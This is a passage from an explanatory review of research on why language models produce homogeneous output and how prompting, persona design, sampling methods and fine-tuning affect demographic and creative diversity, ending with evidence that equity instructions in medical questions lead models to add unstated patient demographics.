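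Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson plausibly attribute the imitation effect to the training text. Web pages rarely state their author's identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people. Their explanation for the lack of variety is less convincing. They argue that learning to predict likely text favors the most common answer, but a model that predicts text well must also give less common answers accurate probabilities.

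Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its answers incoherent, and they still varied less than human answers on three of the four measures.

Users who only want a wide range of ideas may not need demographic personas. In three brainstorming tasks, the researchers tried personas based on personality types, astrological signs, or everyday details such as a cat's name and a favorite meal. In every model, at least one of these alternatives produced as wide a range of answers as demographic labels did. The alternatives also avoid the stereotypes that demographic labels can trigger, such as GPT-4 opening with "Hey sis" when it answered as a Black woman.

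### Newer models still flatten groups

Ziaei tested newer models in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (September 2026). Each persona described a real respondent to the World Values Survey in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values. The models predicted each respondent's answers to six questions. Within each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

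| Model | Spread relative to people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 52.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.60 | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.65 | 51.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.69 | 49.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.73 | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B before post-training | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| The same model after supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |

All the post-trained models had ratios below 1. A higher ratio does not necessarily mean a better simulation, since wrong answers can also vary. Gemini had the widest spread of these models but one of the lowest accuracies. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time.

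A ratio below 1 does not prove flattening either, because the models gave their single most probable answer for each persona. People who share a description can still disagree, so even ideal guesses would vary less than the people themselves. Ziaei estimates that ideal guesses would have a ratio of about 0.31. Comparing one model at different stages of training gives better evidence. Supervised fine-tuning halved the spread but raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. It also created a gap between countries. The ratio had been about 1.2 everywhere, but it fell to 0.81 for five Western countries and 0.43 for seven others, including Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh.

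When asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, GPT-4o's personas all gave the same answer, whereas Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44. A developer may well want a model that never excuses domestic violence, but such a model is a poor guide to what Kenyans think. When Ziaei had GPT-4o estimate the share of people giving each answer and then drew answers from those shares, the answers varied. Accuracy fell by 12 points, as one would expect when random draws replace best guesses.

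Using more detailed personas, or more of them, may not help much. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them take a personality test. They measured what fraction of 2,058 real people gave answers close to those of at least one persona. The fraction ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across models, and raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did not close the gap to full coverage. The researchers combined attributes at random instead of copying real people, so part of the gap may come from an unrealistic set of personas.

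The best available evidence suggests that models released since 2023 still understate the variation within groups, though how much depends on the model and the task. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated "twins" varied less than humans on 154 of 164 outcomes.

### Names and interviews instead of labels

The wording of a persona also affects how stereotyped its answers are. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of prompt on five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. Each prompt signaled identity with a label ("a Hispanic woman"), a list of categories and values, or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). It introduced the persona by addressing the model directly ("You are..."), describing someone in the third person, or presenting an interview in which the persona had already answered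 questions about race and gender.

The models then wrote self-descriptions and social media bios. The researchers counted marked words, which appear significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. Marked words for Black personas included "resilience" and "strength," and those for many non-White personas included "heritage." Names and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models. They also made self-descriptions more varied in meaning in most models, but not in Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B.

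When the prompt used a label and the third person, the larger OLMo 2 model wrote 98.8% of Hispanic personas' self-descriptions in a language other than English, even though the prompts were in English. When the prompt used surnames instead of labels, almost all of them were in English.

Names may reduce stereotypes partly by making the persona's identity less clear. The models treated some surnames that are common among Black Americans as French, as with a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. If a model doesn't treat a persona as Black, its answers will contain fewer stereotypes about Black people, but they also won't add a Black American's perspective.

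The survey results support using an interview format more than using names. Lutz and colleagues compared the models' answers to 100 opinion questions with those of real Americans. In the best model, OLMo 2 7B, the average distance from real opinions was 0.14 with direct labels, 0.14 with names, and 0.12 with labels in an interview. Random answers scored 0.25. The two largest non-OLMo models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers. Llama often identified a group's majority opinion, but in 88% of cases it gave a single option a probability above 0.999, which left almost no room for disagreement within the group.

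### When the model writes the persona

Census records contain few details about a person's life, but a model can fill in the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with about a million personas in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. They drew 1,000 people per US state from census data on age, sex and race, without using a model. They then had six open models add to these profiles by choosing details such as income and education from fixed categories, adding subjective traits such as political views and leisure interests, or writing a free-form description.

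The more the models wrote, the further the simulated opinions moved from real ones. In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the plain census profiles came closest to the actual result. With free-form descriptions, the Democratic candidate won every state. The drift also appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though those results were probably in the training data. Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right, so the drift was not always toward the left.

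Consumer choices shifted too. As personas included more generated detail, they more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There were no human answers to compare these choices with, so the results can't show whether the shift was an error.

The descriptions may have skewed the results because they became more positive as the models wrote more. They often used words such as "love," "proud" and "community" and showed few signs of hardship. All the personas started from the same kind of census sample, so the shares of age, sex and race were the same in every version. Getting these shares right didn't prevent the added details from skewing the results.

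Taking as many details as possible from real people is safer. If the model also invents the gender and ethnicity, even the shares of each group will be wrong, as in the 41-occupation audit, where the generated workers were nearly identical.

### Which groups benefit

An average improvement can hide losses for some groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini looked for such losses in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (September 2026). They had 23 open models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales, first without a demographic profile and then with one, such as "woman" or "Black woman." They compared both sets of ratings with 43,402 judgments by 971 people.

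Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Among models without instruction tuning (a form of post-training), adding a profile moved the ratings closer to those of every group. Among instruction-tuned models, the kind people normally use, the average effect was close to zero. Adding a profile moved their ratings closer to those of White people and men but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women.

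The harm was greatest for offensiveness ratings. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black person was supposed to bring its ratings closer to those of Black raters, but it lowered their similarity by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Black women, similarity fell by 0.087, a modest loss equivalent to moving every rating about a third of a point further from theirs on the five-point scale.

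The next table shows why this happened. It compares each group's real difference from the average rater with the change its profile caused in instruction-tuned models' ratings. Ratings are rescaled to 0–1.

| Group and task | Real difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
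| Asian, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Black, politeness | +0.028 | +0.003 |

Women rated offensiveness almost exactly like the average person, but giving the models a woman's profile made them rate text as if women were more easily offended. With an Asian profile, the models' politeness ratings moved in the wrong direction. Some profiles improved the politeness ratings anyway, because the models' original ratings were too low and almost any increase brought them closer to people's.

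The pattern may not hold for other tasks. In the opinion survey, Lutz and colleagues found that Black personas gave answers closest to those of their real group, and White personas gave answers furthest from theirs. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tested two small models on US survey data and found no consistent overall gain from personas, and answers for some small subgroups became noticeably less accurate.

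Other evidence is more favorable to personas on contested subjects. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that persona prompts generally predicted answers better when people disagreed widely than when most agreed. Without personas, predictions were better when most people agreed.

### Variety across groups and variety within them

Answers can vary because groups differ or because people in the same group disagree. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives say whether they agree with a statement. The table gives invented results for real people and for three sets of personas.

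| Respondents | Liberals who agree | Conservatives who agree | Total who agree | Variation explained by politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 66 | 34 | 100 of 200 | 10% |
| Personas with exaggerated differences | 90 | 10 | 100 of 200 | 64% |
| Personas that always give the group's majority answer | 100 | 0 | 100 of 200 | 100% |
| Personas that ignore politics | 50 | 50 | 100 of 200 | 0% |

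The last column is a statistic called eta-squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}$$

If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the overall average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25 in every row. Among real people, each group's average differs from 0.5 by 0.16, so the variance between groups is 0.16², or about 0.026, which is 10% of the total. In the second row, each group's average differs from 0.5 by 0.4, so the variance between groups is 0.4², or 0.16, which is 64% of the total.

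All four rows have an overall entropy of 1 bit and equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. The difference only appears within the groups. Two randomly chosen liberals would disagree about 45% of the time in the first row, 18% in the second and never in the third.

The second row resembles what Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models the demographic profiles of respondents to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. Each question had only about 100 simulated respondents, which can inflate this statistic by a few points, too little to explain the difference.

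Such exaggeration could mislead someone who uses personas to learn which group most favors a product or policy. In half of the US comparisons, the models identified the wrong group. None of them predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of the most common answer among real people with similar demographics.

Personas can also make groups too similar. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the differences between countries' answers with the real differences. Personas that specified only a country produced differences 184% to 501% as large as the real ones, while detailed personas produced differences 14% to 59% as large. A country label alone seems to prompt national stereotypes, whereas adding many other details can weaken the label's effect. The detailed personas' answers were too similar partly because the researchers drew the personas'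 traits from the same list for every country.

*Population Fidelity* (2026) found that the same model can appear to exaggerate or reduce group differences, depending on whether researchers use its probabilities for each option or its written answers.

Asking directly for the spread of answers is a partial remedy. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also had the models estimate the probability of every possible answer for each profile. On the US survey, this brought the overall results much closer to real ones, lowering the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. But the models' estimates still linked opinion to identity more strongly than real people's answers do.

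## Why does a plain request for diversity often fall short?

A plain request often changes the output, but seldom enough. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested prompts that asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash for more varied teaching materials. The prompts lowered Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording a set of texts shares, by 33.6% and similarity in meaning by 28.0%. But the materials were still 66.2% more alike in wording than human-written ones and 27.3% more alike in meaning.

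A plain request for diversity may fall short for several reasons. Post-training may have narrowed what the model generates. The request affects only one conversation, so it can't spread variety across many users. The model may vary a different attribute from the one the user had in mind, or change how its answer reads more than what it selects. These explanations could all be true, but researchers have tested some far more directly than others.

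### Post-training narrows the output

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by giving five simple prompts, such as "Tell me a story," 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model. At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

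Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of these words in the public training data of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The words were rare in its web text but more common in the stories used for post-training, and they became more common with each stage. At least one appeared in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference training (which uses pairs of better and worse answers) and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning.

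This points to the later stages, but it is only a partial explanation. About nine in ten stories in the preference data contained none of the 11 words, so the model didn't just copy the most common pattern. Many of those other stories feature copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from these and toward harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers. They haven't tested this, and they traced the words in only one model's data.

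*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much variety was lost at each stage of post-training. The study compared 13 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, with 16 answers per prompt. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety in meaning, as a percentage of the variety before post-training.

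| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Both standard versions lost about two-thirds of their variety, but at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to the training data. The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, while the Instruct version drew on a broader mix of sources.

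Some of this loss is desirable because post-training also removes bad answers. Reduced variety among correct answers made up only 38% of the loss on a programming benchmark, but 83% on a test of following precise instructions. The stories became less varied but much better, and both final versions won more than 97% of comparisons against the original model.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) provides the best evidence of cause and effect. The researchers took the difference between a model's weights before and after post-training and added it back in steps, without changing the prompt. The more of the difference they added, the worse the model became at spreading its answers as the prompt specified. The average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.20 to 0.46 in a Qwen model, and from 0.24 to 0.32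 in an OLMo model after supervised fine-tuning alone. Adding 125% of the difference made both worse still. A Qwen model with extensive further training on material other than instructions showed no such decline.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* that part of the narrowing begins with human raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of rated answers, where both answers in a pair had the same prompt and correctness score. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer to which a model without post-training assigned a higher probability.

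Zhang and colleagues then worked out what this preference would do in training. Suppose that several answers are equally good, that $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias, and that $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The trained model's probability for an answer $y$ is then proportional to a power of the original probability:

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

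This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to $1/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ is nine times $\beta$, the effective temperature is 0.1, and a model that chose the name Anna over Mark with probability 0.6 will now choose it with probability 0.98. A small bias among raters can therefore produce nearly identical outputs when the penalty is weak.

The algebra follows from the assumptions, but the evidence for the bias is less conclusive, because the more familiar of two equally correct answers may also be easier to read. Typicality bias also can't explain all of the loss of variety. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. It is also unclear why a preference for typical text would favor "Elara," a name that hardly occurs in OLMo's web fiction.

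Researchers also disagree somewhat about how uniform the output is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that a similarity score means little without a baseline. Its reproduction of an earlier experiment, with 15 models and 50 answers from each, found more than two clusters of answers on all 12 topics. This is a fair objection to claims that all models give the same answer, but it matters less for the post-training experiments, which use the original model as the baseline.

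These experiments show that post-training narrows the output of the open models tested. They don't show that this narrowing is why diversity instructions fail, because none of them compared a plain request for diversity with no request at each training stage. The link is still a reasonable inference. The stories that Thennal D K and Hatzel collected support it, because they stayed alike even when the prompt told the models to differ from earlier stories.

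### One instruction, a thousand conversations

Suppose a field has 200 suitable experts, half of them women, and 1,000 users each ask a model for a diverse list of five. The model gives every user the same three women and two men. Each list is as gender-balanced as a list of five can be, with a gender entropy of 0.97 bits. But all 5,000 recommendations go to the same five people, and the other 195 experts get none.

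If five experts were instead drawn at random for each conversation, each expert would appear on about 25 lists. But the individual lists would be less balanced, and about 60 of the 1,000 users would get five people of the same gender. Getting both balance and coverage requires drawing at random within each group, for example by picking two or three of the 100 women and filling the list from the 100 men.

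A plain request for diversity doesn't make the model vary its answers between conversations. Every conversation starts from the same text, so the model assigns the same probabilities each time. The request may replace the most probable list with a different one that is just as dominant. If users ask for only one expert, for example, the model could name the same woman in every conversation instead of the same man.

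Jang and colleagues tested something very similar. They asked GPT-4o for one answer at a time, in 200 separate calls, and specified how often each answer should come up. When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model answered A in every call. Reversing the percentages changed its answer to B, so the instruction had an effect but never produced a mixture. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model gave 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

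The researchers tried to fix this by changing the prompt. Naming the bias left the average error unchanged at 0.52, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it only to 0.43. The error fell to 0.03 when they asked in a single call for a list of many answers or for the probability of each answer. The model could describe the right mixture but could not produce it one answer at a time. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites earlier work with similar results.

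Raising the temperature was also impractical. On some targets, the model favored one answer so strongly that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

This explanation has been tested the most directly, although the tasks were simple and GPT-4o is no longer a leading model. Five other model families also picked one number disproportionately often. The experiments didn't test requests for demographic variety, where the model's bias toward one answer may be weaker.

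### The model chooses what to vary

A plain request doesn't specify which attribute should vary. In the physics experiment, the word "diverse" brought more women into the lists but didn't reliably change the lists' ethnic mix, while a request for equal ethnic shares did. This comparison comes closest to directly testing the explanation, because the two requests differed mainly in whether they named the attribute.

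A model can also meet the request with trivial changes, as the teaching materials show. Prompts for diversity made the numbers in math problems more varied. Hiding such details before comparing the texts made the reduction in shared wording 25% to 51% smaller. A teacher who wanted different kinds of problem would have received some of the same problems with new numbers.

Image generators provide another example. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (Peinl, 2025) tested four language models that rewrote short prompts, such as a request for a photo of a doctor, before sending them to three image generators. The language models first analyzed which biases were likely, and could then write a separate prompt for each of the four images. The table gives the results for 14 jobs with the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its last column counts the jobs for which all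 four images left out the less common gender.

| Who wrote the prompt | People of color | Women | Jobs with one gender missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (no rewriting) | 25.4% | 39.0% | 12 |
| ChatGPT | 56.9% | 46.6% | 1 |
| Claude | 54.4% | 44.1% | 0 |
| Mistral | 56.1% | 49.1% | 2 |
| Llama | 47.5% | 45.9% | 7 |

Rewriting roughly doubled the share of people of color, to about 55% with three of the four language models. The overall share of women changed much less, even though gender balance within jobs improved a lot. Without rewriting, the results for eight jobs included no women and those for four included no men, and these imbalances partly canceled out in the average.

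Peinl found that ChatGPT and Claude often wrote better image prompts because they described visible features of specific people, while Llama and Mistral more often added only the keyword "diverse." That keyword is of little use to an image generator when the picture shows one person. Some rewritten prompts specified "a diverse group" instead, so the user got a group rather than the single person they had requested.

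The results only partly support this explanation. Llama did worst, as expected, but Mistral did about as well as ChatGPT. Peinl did not run the same prompts with and without the keyword, so the evidence that specific descriptions work better comes only from reading the prompts. The sample was also small, with 14 jobs and four images for each.

Even a careful rewriter can vary the wrong attribute. Image generators mostly drew women for "an emotional person," but the language models that rewrote the prompt varied the person's emotion, age and ethnicity and did little about gender. A plain request for diversity fails in the same way when the model varies different attributes from the ones the user had in mind.

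### Changes in wording and changes in selection

An instruction can also change how a model explains its choices more than it changes the choices. The best evidence concerns academic prestige, not demographics. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a research question and ten computer science papers, and asked for the best one. They then swapped the authors, journals or conferences, and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, but kept the titles and abstracts the same so that the content couldn't explain any change in the recommendation.

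They ran this test with three prompts: a neutral one, a mild instruction to disregard fame, institutions and citation counts, and a strong instruction to judge only the abstract.

| Instruction | Explanations that mention prestige | Recommendations that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The mild instruction removed more than half of the references to prestige but had almost no effect on the choices. The strong instruction cut the references by 24 percentage points and the changed choices by about 13 points. Judging the instructions by the models' explanations would have greatly overestimated how well they worked.

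In the three most capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), the mild instruction increased the share of changed choices by 2.4 to 4.8 points. The increase is statistically significant only for the three models combined, so it may not hold for each of them. The strong instruction reduced the share in all eight models.

In another version of the test, the researchers gave middling papers inflated citation counts and famous institutions. Even the strong instruction only lowered the share of changed recommendations from 21.8% to 21.0%.

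The gap between the change in explanations and the change in recommendations is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The models ran at their default settings, so some recommendations would have changed by chance under any instruction about prestige. Still, chance can't explain why the mild instruction changed the explanations a lot but the recommendations only a little.

The same gap may exist for demographic diversity, but this is an inference. A model told to be diverse could write a paragraph about the value of different backgrounds and then recommend the usual people. For example, the CEOs on Flan-PaLM's final list still came from American companies after a critique had asked for other continents. To test this properly, researchers would need to count both statements about diversity and the people selected, with and without the instruction.

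Olmo 3's stories show a related gap between variety in wording and variety in meaning. During the Think version's post-training, variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of distinct phrases, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader who compared only the wording could mistake similar stories for very different ones.

### What the more successful methods share

Methods that do better than a plain request usually supply something the request leaves out. Constrained prompts, for example, name the dimension to vary. Multilingual prompting sends different prompts in separate calls, so variety no longer depends on the model giving different answers to the same text. Critique and voting shows the model its earlier answers.

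Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each of 100 survey questions as 100 different personas. Varying the phrasing of the question, the order of the options and the position of the persona in the prompt lowered the average distance from real survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words did not produce more varied answers. Requesting the whole distribution in a single call lowered the distance further, to 0.22, but this method doesn't provide an answer from each persona.

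Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, measured the benefit of keeping earlier answers in view. They used 18 open models to collect 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended questions. A randomly chosen model averaged 13.7 distinct answers when asked for one answer at a time, 18.3 when asked for two at a time, and 27.8 when asked for all possible answers in one list.

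With longer lists, average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers near the end of a list were worse than those near the beginning. On another set of questions, the answers were also about a third as long. A list also doesn't solve the problem of the thousand users, who may all receive the same one.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues developed Verbalized Sampling, a method in which the user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. Their prompt tells the model to sample five responses, either from the full range of possible responses or only from unlikely ones. A program can then pick one of the five.

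The idea is that a model with narrow output gives its most typical reply, but what counts as typical depends on the request. "Tell me a joke about coffee" typically gets one well-worn joke. A typical reply to a request for five jokes with their probabilities contains a range of jokes, so even a predictable model has to include some variety.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In creative writing, the method made the texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as asking for one text at a time. The larger GPT and Gemini models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as the smaller ones. Asking for less probable responses increased variety further, so a user can adjust it through the prompt.

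They also applied Verbalized Sampling to a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model at different stages of post-training. Variety in poems was 45.4% in the original model. With an ordinary request, it fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at about 30%, or two-thirds of the original level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the loss of variety on their own, but they tested only one such change, removing the model's reasoning. The Tulu results suggest that a better prompt can recover much, but not all, of the variety.

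People noticed the difference too. The table gives their average ratings for pairs of texts, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One text per request | Five texts per request | Five texts with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. Liu and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling had no clear advantage over a simple request to list all the answers. On questions with a fixed set of correct answers, 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 90% of the set with the simple request, 84% when the simple request also asked for probabilities, and 69% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. The evidence is therefore stronger for asking for several answers together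 than for asking for probabilities.

Verbalized Sampling is meant to recover the mix of answers a model learned before post-training, not to ensure demographic representation. When asked to name US states, Claude 4 Sonnet assigned probabilities close to each state's share of mentions in a large collection of web text. A similar match for CEOs would probably favor famous men, because they dominate writing about CEOs. Users who want a particular balance still have to specify it.

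### Training a model to vary its stories

The alternative to prompting is to change the model. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, to write more varied stories without an instruction to do so. Their method, DivLM, has three main steps:

1. They train the original model, before post-training, on more fiction.
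2. They restore its ability to follow instructions by adding back 60% of the change that post-training had made to its weights.
3. They have it write ten stories per prompt and reward stories that differ from the rest of the group in genre, style, tone and the names they contain.

A story earns the reward for variety only if it meets a minimum standard of quality. Otherwise the model could score well by writing stories that are varied but make no sense.

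Sets of ten stories from the trained Llama model covered an average of 3.4 of the nine genres, up from 1.9. Variety in meaning rose from 42% to 76% of the level in human-written stories for Llama, and from 42% to 60% for Gemma. Human raters gave the trained Llama model 3.9 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 2.8 and 3.0 for two earlier training methods. The raters did not score the model from before this training, so their scores don't show how much of the improvement a reader would notice.

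Two side experiments by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos may help explain why plain requests fail. Restoring more of the post-training made the model follow instructions better but made its stories less varied, which fits the explanation that post-training narrows output. Replacing the named dimensions with a general reward for differences in meaning raised the stories' scores slightly on that measure, but their range of styles didn't improve and their range of tones hardly changed. Even during training, the model could meet a general goal of being different by varying its stories in some ways and neglecting others.

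The method is untested on models larger than 9 billion parameters, and its rewards don't cover characters' gender or ethnicity. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also didn't compare it with a detailed prompt naming the same four dimensions, which would take much less compute. This kind of training makes variety the default, even for users who want a conventional story. *PRISM* (2026) notes that existing methods rarely let users increase diversity on demand, and proposes training a model with a control for it.

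## What else does the instruction change?

A diversity instruction can strongly affect other aspects of a model's output even when it produces less variety than the user wanted. Requests for diverse physicists led to more refusals and more invented names, and models given demographic personas often produced stereotypes. The clearest evidence of these side effects comes from medicine, where researchers can check each answer against a correct one.

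### One added sentence in a medical question

In August 2026, two researchers at Arizona State University published *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*. They tested an equity sentence, which instructs a model to pay attention to disparities between groups of patients. This is similar to a diversity instruction, but it asks the model to consider different groups rather than to vary its output.

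The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions from each of four medical question sets. Each of 47 models answered every question under four conditions, giving 376,000 answers. The conditions differed only in one sentence at the end of the question. The table shows part of each sentence and the diagnosis that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose for one patient under each condition. The patient is a 40-year-old woman with a painless, growing swelling in the neck, symptoms of an overactive thyroid, and a normal blood test for inflammation. The correct answer is silent thyroiditis.

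| Condition | Part of the added sentence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | Silent thyroiditis |
| Nonsense | "avoid aerodynamic shortcuts that don't generalize" | Silent thyroiditis |
| Neutral | "evidence-based reasoning, avoid common diagnostic errors" | Silent thyroiditis |
| Equity | "account for disparities affecting racial and ethnic minorities, LGBTQ+ patients" | Hashimoto's thyroiditis |

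The nonsense sentence controls for the effect of adding any instruction, and the neutral sentence controls for the effect of adding a sensible medical instruction of similar length and structure.

With no extra sentence, 0.7% of answers added a demographic attribute that the question had not stated, such as the patient's race or income. The researchers call this demographic injection. The rate was also 0.7% with the nonsense sentence, but it was 33.1% with the equity sentence, which raised it in all 47 models. In the median model, the rate was 18 times as high with the equity sentence as with the neutral one. Race or ethnicity appeared in 61% of the additions and socioeconomic status in 52%, so some answers added both.

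Stronger models were no less prone to this. The four leading proprietary models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average rate of 49%. The average was 37% in small open models and 19% in models with extra medical training.

The rate also varied with the wording, from 14% to 56% across versions of the equity sentence. Models most often assumed something about the specific patient when given long versions about social determinants of health (living conditions, such as housing and income, that affect health).

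In the thyroid case, the model weighed disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women" and then chose the wrong diagnosis, although the question did not mention the woman's race. This example illustrates the problem but doesn't prove much by itself, because the design calls for only one answer per model, question and condition. The evidence for a real effect comes from the thousands of other answers.

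### How much harm the additions did

Most of the additions were harmless. Of the injected content, 68% was correct and left the answer unchanged, and 91% was general statements about a population, such as which groups have a disease more often. Accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. "Injection" is a loaded word for most of this, because a model that mentions disparities when prompted to account for them is arguably just following instructions.

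The more serious effects were rare. The table gives each one's share of all answers to prompts with the equity sentence, after a second, stricter check. Some answers fall into more than one category.

| Effect | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A demographic remark changed the chosen option | 2.4% |
| The reasoning relied on a stereotype | 0.90% |
| The model assigned an unstated attribute to the patient | 0.71% |
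| The demographic claim was factually wrong | 0.28% |
| The model assigned an attribute to the patient and it changed the option | 0.25% |

The researchers report that 99.8% of the changed options were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the small fall in accuracy. If the equity sentence had turned 2.4% of answers from right to wrong and done nothing else, accuracy would have fallen by 2.4 points, but it fell by only 0.8. Either the sentence also corrected some answers, or the 2.4% includes answers that the models would have got wrong anyway. The researchers don't report accuracy for the two control sentences, so part of the 0.8-point drop may come from adding any sentence at all.

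Answers that assigned an attribute to the patient were right 58% of the time, compared with 73% for answers that did not. The invented attribute may have misled the models, but the models may also have speculated more about the patient when the question was hard.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled every answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also one of the tested models, rechecked the suspicious ones. One person provided all the human labels used for comparison. These weaknesses matter much more for effects that occur in fewer than 3% of answers than for the jump from 0.7% to 33.1%, which only a very inconsistent judge could create. The researchers regard the rates below 3% as minimums because the second judge was strict.

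The test also used only multiple-choice questions, and clinicians don't usually ask for help with a list of options. When someone reads the whole answer, it is less reassuring that the choice stayed the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that assumptions in an explanation, such as whether a patient takes medicine as prescribed, can affect how a clinician interprets and documents the case and chooses follow-up questions.

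The researchers suggest that writing about equity often names demographic groups, so a sentence about equity makes words about race and income more likely to follow. If so, other instructions should have similar effects. For example, "Consider cost-effectiveness" might lead a model to make assumptions about the patient's insurance. The hypothesis is plausible, but the researchers haven't examined the models' internal workings or tested these other instructions.

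### The Gemini images of February 2024

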